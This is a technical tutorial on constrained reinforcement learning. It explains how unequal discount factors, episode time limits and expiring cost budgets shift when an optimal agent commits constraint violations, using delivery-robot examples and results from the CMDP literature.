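# Discount factors, episode length and the timing of constraint violations

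## Reward, cost budgets, discounting and episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do. A common limit is a budget, which lets the agent do something undesirable now and then as long as the total cost stays under a set amount. The budget doesn't by itself determine when the agent incurs that cost.

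A delivery robot works in a town with a pedestrian square. Cutting across the square is faster than going around it, so the robot delivers more parcels, but crossing also puts people at risk. The operator charges one unit of cost per crossing and allows three crossings a day. If every shortcut saves the same time and every crossing counts the same, it makes no difference whether the robot crosses in the morning or the evening. But if an evening crossing counts for less than a morning one, or the operator totals the day's costs before the damage from the last crossing is recorded, the best plan may be to go around the square for most of the day and cross late. Whether it is depends on a few numbers that designers often choose for other reasons.

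### The constrained problem

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step t, the agent is in a state s_t (where the robot is, what it carries), takes an action a_t (turn, drive on, wait) and receives a reward r_t, say 1 for a delivered parcel. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the time step.

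A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, has a cost c_t at each step as well as a reward. The standard treatment is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), in which a single controller optimises one objective while keeping others within fixed bounds. His motivating problems came from engineering, where typical costs were delays and losses. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, later proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for research on agents that must stay safe while they learn, and released Safety Gym, a set of simulated test environments.

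Written out, the problem is to find the policy π that

maximises E_π [ Σ γ_r^t r_t ]

subject to E_π [ Σ γ_c^t c_t ] ≤ d.

E_π is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, and d is the cost budget. The sums cover the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, either forever or until the episode (one run of the task from start to reset) ends. The discount factors γ_r and γ_c are numbers between 0 and 1 that reduce an outcome's weight for each step it lies in the future. This version, with separate factors for reward and cost, follows *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), which lists it among the most popular of seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Some of the others limit the cost of each step, or require every run, not just the average, to stay within budget.

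Much of the theory uses one discount factor for the reward and all the costs. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2019) proves that in this setting, under some technical conditions, a stationary policy can be optimal, although it may have to randomise. The robot might toss a weighted coin each time it reaches the square. Using different discount factors makes the problem harder, and in general even checking whether any policy satisfies all the constraints can become computationally intractable.

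### The price of cost

How much reward should a crossing bring before it is worth a unit of the budget? The standard way to answer is to fold the constraint into the objective. Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy and J_c(π) for its expected discounted cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ ( J_c(π) − d ),

where λ is a number of at least zero, the Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ the term λd is the same for all policies, so it drops out of the comparison between them. If reward and cost share a discount factor, what remains is an ordinary problem without constraints, in which the agent earns r_t − λc_t at each step. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. At a price of 3, the robot should cross the square only when the shortcut is worth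 more than three parcels.

Training programs usually have to find the price as they go. They start from some λ, improve the policy against the penalised reward, measure the cost, and then apply the update

λ ← λ + α ( J_c(π) − d ),

with a small step size α and a floor at zero. If the robot spends more than its budget, crossing gets dearer; if it spends less, crossing gets cheaper. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, supplied part of the justification for working with prices at all, by showing that under certain conditions the priced problem and the constrained one have the same optimal value. His result covers discounted cost as a special case.

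The optimal λ does not always single out the best constrained policy, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. Suppose the best constrained policy tosses a coin to decide whether to cross or go round, because always crossing would break the budget and never crossing would leave it unused. At the optimal λ, crossing and going round must then give the same penalised reward, since otherwise always choosing the better one would beat the coin toss. Always crossing therefore also maximises the penalised reward, even though it breaks the budget. So λ sets how many parcels offset one crossing, but it may not determine how often the policy crosses.

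Combining reward and cost into one penalised reward also depends on both having the same discount factor. Wachi and colleagues state the identity that justifies this step for the case γ_r = γ_c. If the factors differ, the weight of cost relative to reward changes from step to step.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

With γ = 0.99, an outcome has weight 1 at step 0, 0.37 at step 100, 0.0066 at step 500 and about 0.00004 at step 999. One crossing at the start therefore adds as much to a discounted cost total as roughly 150 crossings around step 500, or about 23,000 at step 999.

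The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, is a handy summary of the discount factor. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. It is a rule of thumb rather than a cut-off, since at γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps hold about 63 per cent of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more precise definition, the number of steps that hold all but a chosen share ε of the weight. For geometric discounting, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up, or 299 steps at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05.

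Even an operator who cares about every parcel and every pedestrian equally has reasons to discount. A sum of rewards over an endless run can be infinite, in which case it can't be used to tell which of two policies is better. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum never exceeds 100. Discounting also makes learning easier. Many algorithms repeatedly revise their estimates of how much reward will follow from each state. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that each exact revision shrinks the error in these estimates to at most γ times its previous size. This guarantee is lost without discounting. A lower γ also makes the estimates that guide learning less noisy, but biases them towards the short term.

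Another justification for discounting is that γ can describe the task itself, if the process has a chance 1−γ of stopping at every step, whatever the agent does. The chance that it is still running at step t is then γ^t, so the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted total up to the random stop. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies this to a plant with hourly decisions and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. The discount factor is then about 0.999998, which gives an effective horizon of about 56 years. With the same hourly steps, a factor of 0.99 would describe a plant that lasts about four days on average.

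Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discounting that is part of the task from artificial discounting, which is added to make the algorithm work. The difference matters for safety. If the robot really does face a 1 per cent risk of breakdown at every step, it will probably never reach a crossing planned for step 500, and a weight of 0.0066 correctly reflects the expected harm there. If the robot is certain to still be driving at step 500, the pedestrians face the full risk, and the same weight understates it.

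### Real endings and time limits

An episode can end because the task has reached a final state, such as a robot delivering its last parcel or falling into a canal, or because it has reached a time limit, although the task could have continued. Software has not always distinguished the two. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used library of training environments, calls the first case termination and the second truncation. Many standard tasks have both. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), the common simulated walking and running tasks stop after 1,000 steps by default, and several also end early if the character falls. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon covers a tenth of a 1,000-step episode.

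After a true ending, the learning program should set the value of the future to zero, because no more reward can come. After a time limit, it should add an estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to receive. Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a racing car that has to finish a fixed number of laps. If the race truly ends at the line, a car that would crash just beyond it loses nothing. If the finish is only a time limit, the car should drive as though the race went on, which makes its last lap slightly slower but safer.

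The right treatment depends on the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish tasks that naturally last a fixed time from open-ended tasks that have time limits only during training, to give the agent more varied experience. In a fixed-length task the sum is finite anyway, so γ = 1 is allowed, though they note that practitioners usually keep it below 1. The best action may then depend on how many steps remain. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds. An agent can act on that difference only if it is time-aware, meaning that its input includes the remaining steps or lets it infer them. The robot's best action may likewise depend on the time left if it works a fixed shift, but not if it will work for years and was merely trained in runs of 1,000 steps.

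### Violations, overruns and three mismatches

A violation is a single step at which the agent incurs cost by doing something restricted, while an overrun is a total cost above the budget. If three crossings are allowed, a robot that crosses twice has committed two violations but no overrun. The CMDP constraint is looser than a ban on overruns because it applies to the average total cost. A robot that stays out of the square on half of its days and crosses six times on each of the others averages three crossings a day, so it satisfies the constraint despite overrunning on half of its days. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a limit on expected total cost does not distinguish how the costs accrue, so rare severe events can count the same as frequent mild ones.

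Whether a budget is appropriate depends on what the cost represents. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) considers a limit on the whole run suitable for costs such as energy use, and a limit at every step essential for avoiding accidents. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget to zero and notes that most earlier work allows a positive one. When the budget d is 0, the timing of violations within the counted steps does not matter in principle, because even a violation with a weight of 0.00004 exceeds the budget. When d is positive, some violations are allowed, and the best policy has some freedom over when they occur.

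Three mismatches affect that choice. The first is between the two discount factors. If γ_c is smaller than γ_r, the cost of a crossing is discounted faster than the reward from the parcels it helps to deliver, so the longer the robot waits to cross, the more discounted reward it gets per unit of discounted cost. This ratio is highest at the start if γ_c is larger.

Equal discount factors do not remove the second mismatch, between the discounted cost in the constraint and the harm that people count. A city council, for example, would count every pedestrian hit equally, whether early or late in the day. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) defines its problem with discounted cost but notes that many safe reinforcement learning tasks limit the undiscounted sum over the episode. Such a limit has to be converted before it can be used with discounted cost.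 *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) does this by assuming that violations are spread evenly over time, so a permitted rate of 0.1 violations per step becomes a discounted budget of roughly 0.1/(1−0.99) = 10.

The conversion is only as accurate as that assumption. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that violates with probability 0.1 at every step commits 100 violations on average and just meets the discounted budget of 10. An agent that violates at every step from the start can commit only 10 violations without exceeding the budget. An agent that commits no violations for the first 230 steps can violate at every one of the remaining 770 and still stay within it. If each violation brings the same gain and γ_r is also 0.99, the three earn nearly the same discounted reward, so the objective does little to discourage the policy with 770 violations.

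The third mismatch is between the length of the episode and how long consequences last. When the return stops at a time limit, the agent's objective excludes everything after it, as Pardo and colleagues point out, and the agent may learn to take more risks as the limit approaches. Suppose the robot clips a market stall at step 990, but the operator records the cost only when the stallholder complains at step 1,050. If the episode stops at step 1,000 and the training program treats that as a true ending, the cost never enters the sum. Setting both discount factors to 1 would not help, because the sum has no term for step 1,050.

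## How unequal discounting of reward and cost shifts violations in time

Suppose the same restricted act is available at every step. It always brings the same extra reward r at the same cost c, and it changes nothing about what the agent can do later. A delivery robot whose every trip passes the pedestrian square comes close to this. Let p_t be the probability that the agent violates at step t. Apart from the constant λd, the Lagrangian splits into one term per step:

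Σ p_t ( γ_r^t r − λ γ_c^t c ).

The terms don't interact, so the agent should violate wherever the bracket is positive and abstain wherever it is negative. The bracket is positive when γ_r^t r exceeds λ γ_c^t c, or equivalently when (γ_r/γ_c)^t > λc/r. If γ_r is greater than γ_c, the left side grows with t, and taking logarithms gives

t > ln(λc/r) / ln(γ_r/γ_c).

If γ_r is larger than γ_c, the agent avoids violations until that step and then violates at every opportunity. If γ_c is larger, ln(γ_r/γ_c) is negative and dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the agent violates early and then stops. The bracketed term is zero exactly at the threshold, so the agent can choose at random whether to violate there, which lets it use exactly its full budget.

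At step t, one unit of cost offsets λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t units of reward received at the same step. With γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.95, the weight of cost relative to reward drops by about 4 per cent a step and halves roughly every 17 steps. A shortcut whose cost outweighs its reward now therefore becomes worth taking later, although it saves no more time and endangers people just as much. A fixed penalty per crossing cannot reproduce a weight that changes with the step. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states the general point in its title, where a Markovian reward is one that depends only on the current state and action.

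### A worked example

Suppose each violation brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the episode never ends, and the discounted cost budget is 1. The discount factors are γ_r = 0.99 for reward and γ_c = 0.95 for cost. Violating at every step would have a discounted cost of 1/(1−0.95) = 20, which exceeds the budget.

The agent could violate once at step 0. That uses the whole budget and earns 1.

The agent could also violate the constraint at a constant rate. Violating with probability p at every step gives a discounted cost of 20p, so the budget allows p = 0.05. The discounted reward is then 0.05/(1−0.99) = 5, and the agent commits 50 violations on average in the first 1,000 steps.

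The agent could instead delay its violations. Violating at every step from step n onwards has a discounted cost of 20 × 0.95^n, which first falls below the budget of 1 at n = 59, where it is about 0.970. The remaining 0.030 of the budget allows a violation with probability 0.59 at step 58, when a violation costs 0.051. This policy earns a discounted reward of 100 × 0.99^59 + 0.59 × 0.99^58, or about 55.6, and produces about 942 violations in the first 1,000 steps.

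No policy within the budget earns more than the waiting policy. The coin toss at step 58 requires the bracket to be zero there, so λ = (0.99/0.95)^58, or about 10.9. With this multiplier, the waiting policy's violations follow the timing rule exactly, so it maximises the Lagrangian. It also uses the whole budget, so any policy that earned more within the budget would have a higher Lagrangian, which is impossible.

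The agent therefore satisfies its constraint while breaking the rule at almost every step. The 942 violations from step 59 onwards have a smaller total discounted cost than a single violation at the start, so they stay within the budget as the operator wrote it.

Tightening the budget does little to limit the waiting agent. With a budget of 0.1, an agent that violates at a constant rate has to cut its violations over the first 1,000 steps from 50 to 5. The waiting agent only has to delay its first violation until around step 103, and it still commits about 897 over the same period. Each further tenfold cut in the budget delays the start by another 45 steps, and only a budget of zero rules out this strategy entirely.

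Bringing the discount factors closer together weakens the incentive to wait but does not remove it. If γ_c is 0.98 instead of 0.95, the constant-rate policy earns 2 and the waiting policy about 14.3. The waiting agent holds off until around step 193, because a violation at any given step now uses more of the budget, and commits about 806 violations in the first 1,000 steps.

### The same example with the factors swapped

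Now let γ_r = 0.95 and γ_c = 0.99. Reward fades faster than cost, and the agent should spend everything at step 0. The proof takes one line. The discounted reward of any policy is

Σ 0.95^t p_t = Σ (0.95/0.99)^t × 0.99^t p_t ≤ Σ 0.99^t p_t ≤ 1.

The last sum is the discounted cost, which the budget limits to 1. The ratio (0.95/0.99)^t equals 1 only at t = 0, so a policy reaches a reward of 1 only by violating at step 0 and never again. To stay within the budget while violating at every step from some point on, a policy would have to wait until about step 458, when the total remaining discounted reward is about a billionth.

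With a larger budget, the agent still violates the constraint from the start of the episode but stops later. A budget of 10 allows violations at steps 0 to 9 and part of one at step 10. For an operator who counts every violation equally, this is much better than late violations, because early violations use up the budget fastest and so fewer fit within it. It is less attractive if the early steps are the dangerous ones, for instance because nobody has checked the robot's brakes yet.

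### Equal factors and the tie between early and late

If both factors are 0.99, discounted reward and discounted cost are the same sum in this example, so every policy that uses the whole budget earns a discounted reward of exactly 1, regardless of when it violates the constraint. But the number of violations depends on when they occur. In a run of 1,000 steps, the same budget allows one violation at step 0 or about 542 at the end.

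The table below compares the three kinds of policy on an endless run with a discounted budget of 1. Each cell gives the discounted reward, then the expected number of violations in the first 1,000 steps.

| Discount factors | Violate once at step 0 | Violate at a constant rate | Wait, then violate always |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.95 | 1; 1 violation | 5; 50 violations | 55.6; 942 violations |
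| γ_r = 0.95, γ_c = 0.99 | 1; 1 violation | 0.2; 10 violations | about 0.000000001; 542 violations |
| γ_r = γ_c = 0.99 | 1; 1 violation | 1; 10 violations | 1; 542 violations |

*Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses the same discount factor for reward and cost. This removes the incentive to delay violations that unequal factors create, but one violation and 542 still score equally, so something else must determine which the optimiser selects.

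A small trend in the reward is enough to shift violations in time. If the reward from a violation grows by a fraction g each step, this is equivalent to replacing γ_r with γ_r(1+g). Suppose the robot's shortcut becomes 0.1 per cent more valuable each step because demand for parcels is rising. The effective reward factor is then 0.99099 against a cost factor of 0.99, so waiting is better under the timing rule. Over 1,000 steps, a single violation at step 0 earns 1, while saving the budget for the end earns about 1.75.

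If the reward grows by only 0.001 per cent a step, or 1 per cent over the whole run, the late policy earns about half a per cent more than the early one. An exact optimiser would choose the late policy for that gain and commit 542 violations. A learning program with noisy estimates might not detect the difference, and the timing of its violations would then depend on where it started and how it explored. If the reward shrinks over time, the early policy earns more, which shifts the violations towards step 0.

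### Several discount factors in general

Real tasks have more than one state, and crossing the square affects where the robot goes next. Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz worked out the general theory in the 1990s for reasons unrelated to safety. *Mixed Criteria*, their later survey chapter, gives examples from manufacturing and computing. If a production cost falls geometrically as a manufacturer gains experience, its total behaves like a discounted cost, and the rate of decline need not match the interest rate.

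A weighted discounted criterion is a sum of several discounted rewards, each with its own discount factor. The Lagrangian with unequal factors has this form, with reward discounted at γ_r and a negative reward of λ per unit of cost discounted at γ_c.

With a single discount factor and no constraint, a finite problem always has a stationary optimal policy. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (Feinberg and Shwartz, issued as a report in 1991 and published in 1994) shows that with two factors there may be no stationary policy even close to optimal, with or without randomisation. Example 7.1 in their survey chapter illustrates how a seemingly small variation on ordinary discounting can lead to quite different optimal behaviour.

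The one-state problem shows why. With cost weighted by 10.9, a policy that violates with probability p at every step earns 100p in reward and loses 10.9 × 20p for its cost, for a score of about −119p. The best stationary policy is therefore never to violate, which scores 0. The waiting policy scores 55.6 − 10.9 = 44.7. Violating lowers the score early and raises it late, but a stationary policy in a single state has to violate with the same probability at every step.

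A stationary policy can shift violations in time if the state itself changes with time, for example because it includes a clock or a battery that runs down. The proof that an optimal policy exists uses this idea. *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) explains that one can add the step number to the state and fold the differences in discounting into a reward that depends on the step. The result is an ordinary problem with one discount factor, and its stationary optimal policy becomes a policy that depends on the current state and the step in the original problem.

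#### The largest factor decides late behaviour

In a finite problem, some optimal policy is fixed from a certain step N onwards. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, set out the argument and extend it to a wider class of discount functions. Under a weighted discounted criterion, an optimal policy eventually uses only actions that are optimal for the component with the largest discount factor alone.

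If γ_r is greater than γ_c and the weight on cost is finite, the robot will eventually drive as though crossing the square had no cost. A higher weight delays this change but doesn't prevent it. If γ_c is greater, the robot will eventually keep its cost as low as possible and use reward only to choose between actions with equally low cost.

The proof compares ε, the smallest loss that a single wrong action can cause in the first, slowly discounted component, with D, the largest difference that the choice of policy can make to the second component. If the first component has discount factor β₁ and the second has a smaller factor β₂, the second component's relative weight at step n is (β₂/β₁)^n. Once (β₂/β₁)^n D is less than ε, no gain on the second component can make up for a mistake on the first.

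In the one-state example, ε is 1, since skipping a violation gives up a reward of 1, and D is 20 × 10.9, or about 219. The condition first holds at step 131. The actual switch comes at step 59, so the bound is safe but loose. It is loose because it compares one lost reward with the largest difference the entire future could make to the cost.

The procedure for computing an optimal policy first finds the best actions in each state for the component with the largest discount factor. If each state has only one best action, those actions form the permanent late policy. If some states have ties, the procedure keeps only the tied actions there and chooses among them using the component with the next-largest factor. The first N steps are then a fixed-length planning problem, which the procedure can solve backwards from the known value of the late policy.

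A faster-fading reward can determine the optimal policy when policies tie on the slowest-fading part of the other reward, as an example by Carmon shows. An agent starts in a lower state. It can stay there and earn 6 a step, or give up one step's reward to move permanently to an upper state, where it earns 8 a step plus 100 of a second kind of reward. The weight of the first kind at step n is the average of 0.75^n and 0.25^n, while the second kind has weight 0.25^n. The agent should stay if only the first kind counts, but the optimal policy for both kinds together is to move. The part of the first reward discounted at 0.75 is worth 12 either way, so the choice depends on the rewards discounted at 0.25. Across both kinds, these are worth about 34.7 for moving and 4 for staying.

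#### Adding the constraint back

The results so far take the penalty per unit of cost as given. Feinberg and Shwartz studied the constrained problem itself in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), where the objective and the constraints can each combine several discount factors. They prove that if any policy satisfies the constraints, there is an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic from some step onwards. Before that step, the policy may vary with time and randomise between actions, but randomisation adds at most as many extra actions in total as there are constraints.

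The waiting policy in the worked example fits this description. The example has one constraint, and the policy uses one coin toss, at step 58, after which it always violates the constraint. The theorem does not require the permanent late policy to be safe.

With a single discount factor, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) guarantees an optimal stationary policy that needs at most one extra action per constraint. In the example with both factors at 0.99, such a policy violates with probability 0.01 at every step, so it adds only one action but randomises forever. The 1995 paper's bound on randomisation over a whole run was new even for this case. Two other policies satisfy that bound. One violates once, at step 0, and the other waits until step 458, tosses one coin and violates from then on. All three policies are optimal, and the theorems don't single out the one with the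 fewest violations.

*Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999), also by Feinberg and Shwartz, gives an algorithm for the case closest to safe reinforcement learning, in which one discounted total is optimised subject to one constraint with a different discount factor. In *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, Dolgov and Durfee (2005) searched only among policies that neither randomise nor change with time, because this made problems with several discount factors computationally feasible. In the one-state example, this restriction leaves two policies: always violating, which has a cost of 20, and never violating, which earns no reward. It would rule out waiting before violating, but also randomly violating at a constant rate, which can earn 5 units of reward within the budget.

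### Two factors as two random lifetimes

One discount factor can describe a random stopping time, but Shwartz's *Death and Discounting* shows that two factors can't in general be read as reward and cost running on different time scales. A sum of costs with different factors corresponds to a process with partial information.

Suppose that at each step of the worked example, the robot's deliveries have a 1 per cent chance of ending and the meter that counts crossings has a 5 per cent chance of breaking for good. The chance that the meter still works at step t is 0.95^t, which is only about 5 per cent at step 58. If the robot could see the meter, its best plan would depend on whether the meter had broken. The waiting policy is the best plan for a robot that can't see the meter and has to go by these odds.

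Setting γ_c < γ_r is justified if harm really becomes less likely with time, perhaps because the square is due to close to pedestrians and could do so on any day. Otherwise, the smaller factor treats later harm as if the meter recording it might have failed.

### Discounted cost with long-run average reward

Reward can also be averaged over the long run instead of discounted. Krass, Filar and Sinha studied a combination of the two in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* (1992). What happens in any finite period at the start doesn't affect the long-run average, while discounted reward depends mostly on the near future. Feinberg and Shwartz trace the first such combination to a 1982 system for managing a state's road surfaces.

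Here the incentive to postpone violations can be so strong that no optimal policy exists. In the single-state example, the agent's score is now its average reward per step minus λ times its discounted cost, with γ_c = 0.95. If it violates at every step from step n onwards, its average reward is 1 for any n, and its score is 1 − 20λ × 0.95^n. Starting later always improves the score, but never starting gives 0, which is worse than any sufficiently late start.

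Krass, Filar and Sinha proved that a policy that is stationary from some step onwards can still get arbitrarily close to the best possible score. In the example with λ = 1, becoming stationary at step 149 is enough to come within 0.01 of it. Feinberg and Shwartz mention a related result by Ghosh and Marcus for continuous-time processes, where a nearly optimal policy can follow the discounted criterion until a fixed time and then switch to the average one. Feinberg and Shwartz consider it easier to combine short-term and long-term goals by using two discount factors, one of them close to 1, because an optimal policy then exists whenever the states and actions are finite.

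Endless postponement also occurs when the undiscounted part of the problem is a requirement. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) considers an agent that must reach a target state while keeping its discounted cost low. In the paper's example, the agent can stay at the start at no cost or take a costly action. The longer it stays, the smaller the discounted cost of acting, but if it stays forever it never reaches the target, so again there is no best policy. The same problem arises when staying has a cost of 0.1 per step, if the discount factor is below 0.1.

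### What the theorems assume

A fixed late policy is guaranteed only when the sets of states and actions are finite. Carmon points out that with infinite sets, the loss from a wrong action can be arbitrarily small, so there may be no step after which the largest discount factor always determines the best action. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) finds that, for objectives that account for risk as well as the average outcome, finite problems also have an optimal policy that eventually stops changing, but problems with infinitely many states may not.

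The weights also have to be geometric, or a suitable combination of geometric weights. Carmon and Shwartz give an example in which rewards on every sixth step count double. The agent repeatedly chooses between a two-step loop with a reward of 3 and a four-step loop with a reward of 4. With a base factor of 0.45, Carmon calculates that alternating between the loops to hit the double steps earns 8.19, while always taking the same loop earns at most 8.17. The optimal policy never settles on one loop. A cost that counted double at regular intervals could likewise give an agent a lasting reason to time its violations around those steps.

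For safe reinforcement learning, the most demanding assumptions are that the agent knows the rewards, costs and transition probabilities in advance, and that it optimises exactly over the whole future from the first step. It must also be able to represent a plan that changes at step 58. In the one-state example, a trained agent with no way to track the time step couldn't carry out that plan, however strong the incentive.

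The budget applies to cost discounted to step 0. If an agent replanned at step 59 with a new budget of 1, the remaining cost of its original plan, discounted to step 59, would be twenty times that budget.

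## Why violations can gather at the end of an episode

Violations can move towards the end of an episode even without discounting. One possible cause is that the episode ends before the consequences of a violation arrive, so the agent never faces them. Another is that the agent has a budget of violations that expires when the episode ends, so an unused violation loses value as time runs out. Both make the agent more willing to violate the constraint late in the episode, so they are easy to confuse. But they depend on different features of the task, and only one of them reliably produces a cluster of violations at the end.

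### Consequences that arrive too late to count

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, numbered 0 to 99, and both discount factors equal 1. At every step, the delivery robot can cut through a market. This gains 1 but damages a stall, and ten steps later the stallholder's complaint brings a penalty of 3. Each shortcut therefore loses 2 overall when the penalty is included.

Backward induction finds the best policy by settling the last decision first and working backward. If the robot takes the shortcut at step 99, the complaint arrives at step 109, after the count has stopped, so the robot gains 1 and should take the shortcut. The same is true of every step back to 90. At step 89, the shortcut loses 2 because the complaint arrives at step 99 and still counts. Since one shortcut doesn't change the gain or loss from another, the robot should avoid the shortcut at step 89 and every earlier step.

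The robot therefore stays out of the market for 90 steps and then cuts through it ten times in a row, for a score of 10. If the operator included the complaints that arrive after the episode ends, the same ten shortcuts would score −20.

Discounting can produce the same behaviour throughout the episode. With a shared discount factor below about 0.896, a cost of 3 ten steps ahead is discounted to less than 1, so the agent gains by taking the shortcut at every step. The effective horizon is then under ten steps, so the agent gives little weight to the complaint.

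#### Costs that persist

Many harms do not arrive in one lump. Suppose an act gains g, and write h(k) for the cost it causes k steps later. In an episode of T steps, an act at step t is worth doing if

h(0) + h(1) + … + h(T−1−t) < g.

The sum includes only the costs that fall within the episode, so it has fewer terms when the agent acts later. If costs are never negative, an act that is worthwhile at one step is therefore also worthwhile at every later step. The number of remaining steps at which the act becomes worthwhile depends on g and h but not on T, so a longer episode has the same number of affected steps, and they make up a smaller share of the episode.

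The table applies this to three acts that each gain 1. The last three columns give the share of steps on which the act yields a net benefit.

| Cost of the act | When it pays | 20-step episode | 100-step episode | 1,000-step episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, ten steps later | last 10 steps | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 at each of the next ten steps | last 4 steps | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 at every later step | last 20 steps | 100% | 20% | 2% |

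The first two acts do the same total harm, but spreading the harm out shrinks the window from ten steps to four, because part of it occurs before the episode ends. The third act does lasting damage, which never adds up to more than the gain within a 20-step episode. If an operator split 1,000 steps of work into fifty such episodes, the agent would do the third act at every step, compared with only 20 times in a single 1,000-step run. If the agent can do the lasting damage only once, it waits until the last step, where it keeps the whole gain.

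Weighting cost more heavily helps only if some of the cost still falls inside the episode. Making the third act's cost ten times as large shortens its window from 20 steps to two. But for a market shortcut taken in the last ten steps, a complaint cost of 300 has no more effect than a cost of 3, because none of it falls inside the episode. Even a cost budget of zero would not stop these shortcuts, since their recorded cost is zero. To stop them, the operator would have to count the cost that falls after the episode ends.

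All this assumes a time-aware agent, since any other agent has to treat all steps alike. If an agent without time awareness takes the market shortcut at every step of a T-step episode, with T at least 10, it gains T and is penalized for T−10 complaints, for a total of 30 − 2T. This is positive only if T is below 15. In a 100-step episode, such an agent never takes the shortcut, although it has the same objective as the time-aware agent, which takes it ten times.

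### A permit that expires

Now suppose every cost is incurred immediately and isn't discounted. The robot works a ten-step shift and has a permit to cross the pedestrian square once. At each step it sees how much time a crossing would save, a random amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and decides whether to use the permit. It can't go back to an earlier opportunity, and an unused permit expires at the end of the shift.

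Let v_n be the expected value of an unused permit with n opportunities still to come. The permit is worth nothing when no opportunities remain, so v_0 = 0. With one opportunity left, the robot should take it whatever its value, which is 0.5 on average, so v_1 = 0.5.

With n left, the robot sees an amount x and compares it with v_{n−1}, the value of keeping the permit. The amount falls below v_{n−1} with probability v_{n−1}, and the robot then waits. Otherwise it crosses, and gains on average the midpoint between v_{n−1} and 1. Adding the two cases gives

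v_n = v_{n−1} × v_{n−1} + (1 − v_{n−1}) × (1 + v_{n−1})/2 = (1 + v_{n−1}²)/2.

This is a classic problem in optimal stopping, and *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) traces the recursion to a 1956 paper by Moser. The values start at 0 with no opportunities left and rise to 0.5, 0.625, 0.695 and so on, reaching 0.850 with nine left. In reverse order, they are the lowest values the robot should accept at each step, from the first to the last.

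| Step | Least amount worth accepting | Chance of using a permit that is still unused | Share of all episodes that use it at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 15% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 0.836 | 16% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 0.820 | 18% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 20% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 0.775 | 22% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 0.742 | 26% | 9.3% |
| 7 | 0.695 | 30% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 0.625 | 38% | 7.0% |
| 9 | 0.500 | 50% | 5.8% |
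| 10 | 0 | 100% | 5.8% |

The approaching deadline makes the robot accept steadily smaller gains for crossing, until at the last step it crosses for any gain at all. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on stopping problems, describes a seller who can wait indefinitely but pays a fixed amount c for each new offer. The seller's prospects are the same after every refusal, so the lowest acceptable offer never changes. For offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 1 − √(2c), as long as c is at most 0.5. At c = 0.02, the seller requires at least 0.8 at both the first offer and the hundredth.

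A robot with more than one permit has to compare x with the value it would lose by having one permit fewer. If five opportunities remain after the present one, a robot with one permit crosses 22 per cent of the time and a robot with two crosses 37 per cent, because the second permit is worth less than the first. The robot's best action therefore depends on the remaining budget as well as the time left.

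### A rising rate without a late cluster

In the last two columns of the table, the chance that the robot uses a permit it still holds rises from 15 to 100 per cent, while the share of episodes with a crossing falls from 15 per cent at the first step to about 6 per cent at the last.

Every robot that reaches the last step with an unused permit uses it, but few robots do reach it with one, so few crossings happen there. About 64 per cent of all crossings fall in the first half of the shift. The average crossing comes at step 4.6, compared with 5.5 if a robot picked its step at random.

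Longer episodes make the contrast sharper. Gnedin (2026), in *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution*, solves the mirror-image problem, where the aim is to accept a low number, and derives the limit for many steps. The chance that the permit is still unused after a fraction r of the episode approaches (1−r)², and the average time of use is a third of the way through. Agents therefore use about 19 per cent of the permits in the first tenth of the episode and only 1 per cent in the last tenth, although the rate of use among agents that still hold a permit keeps rising until the end.

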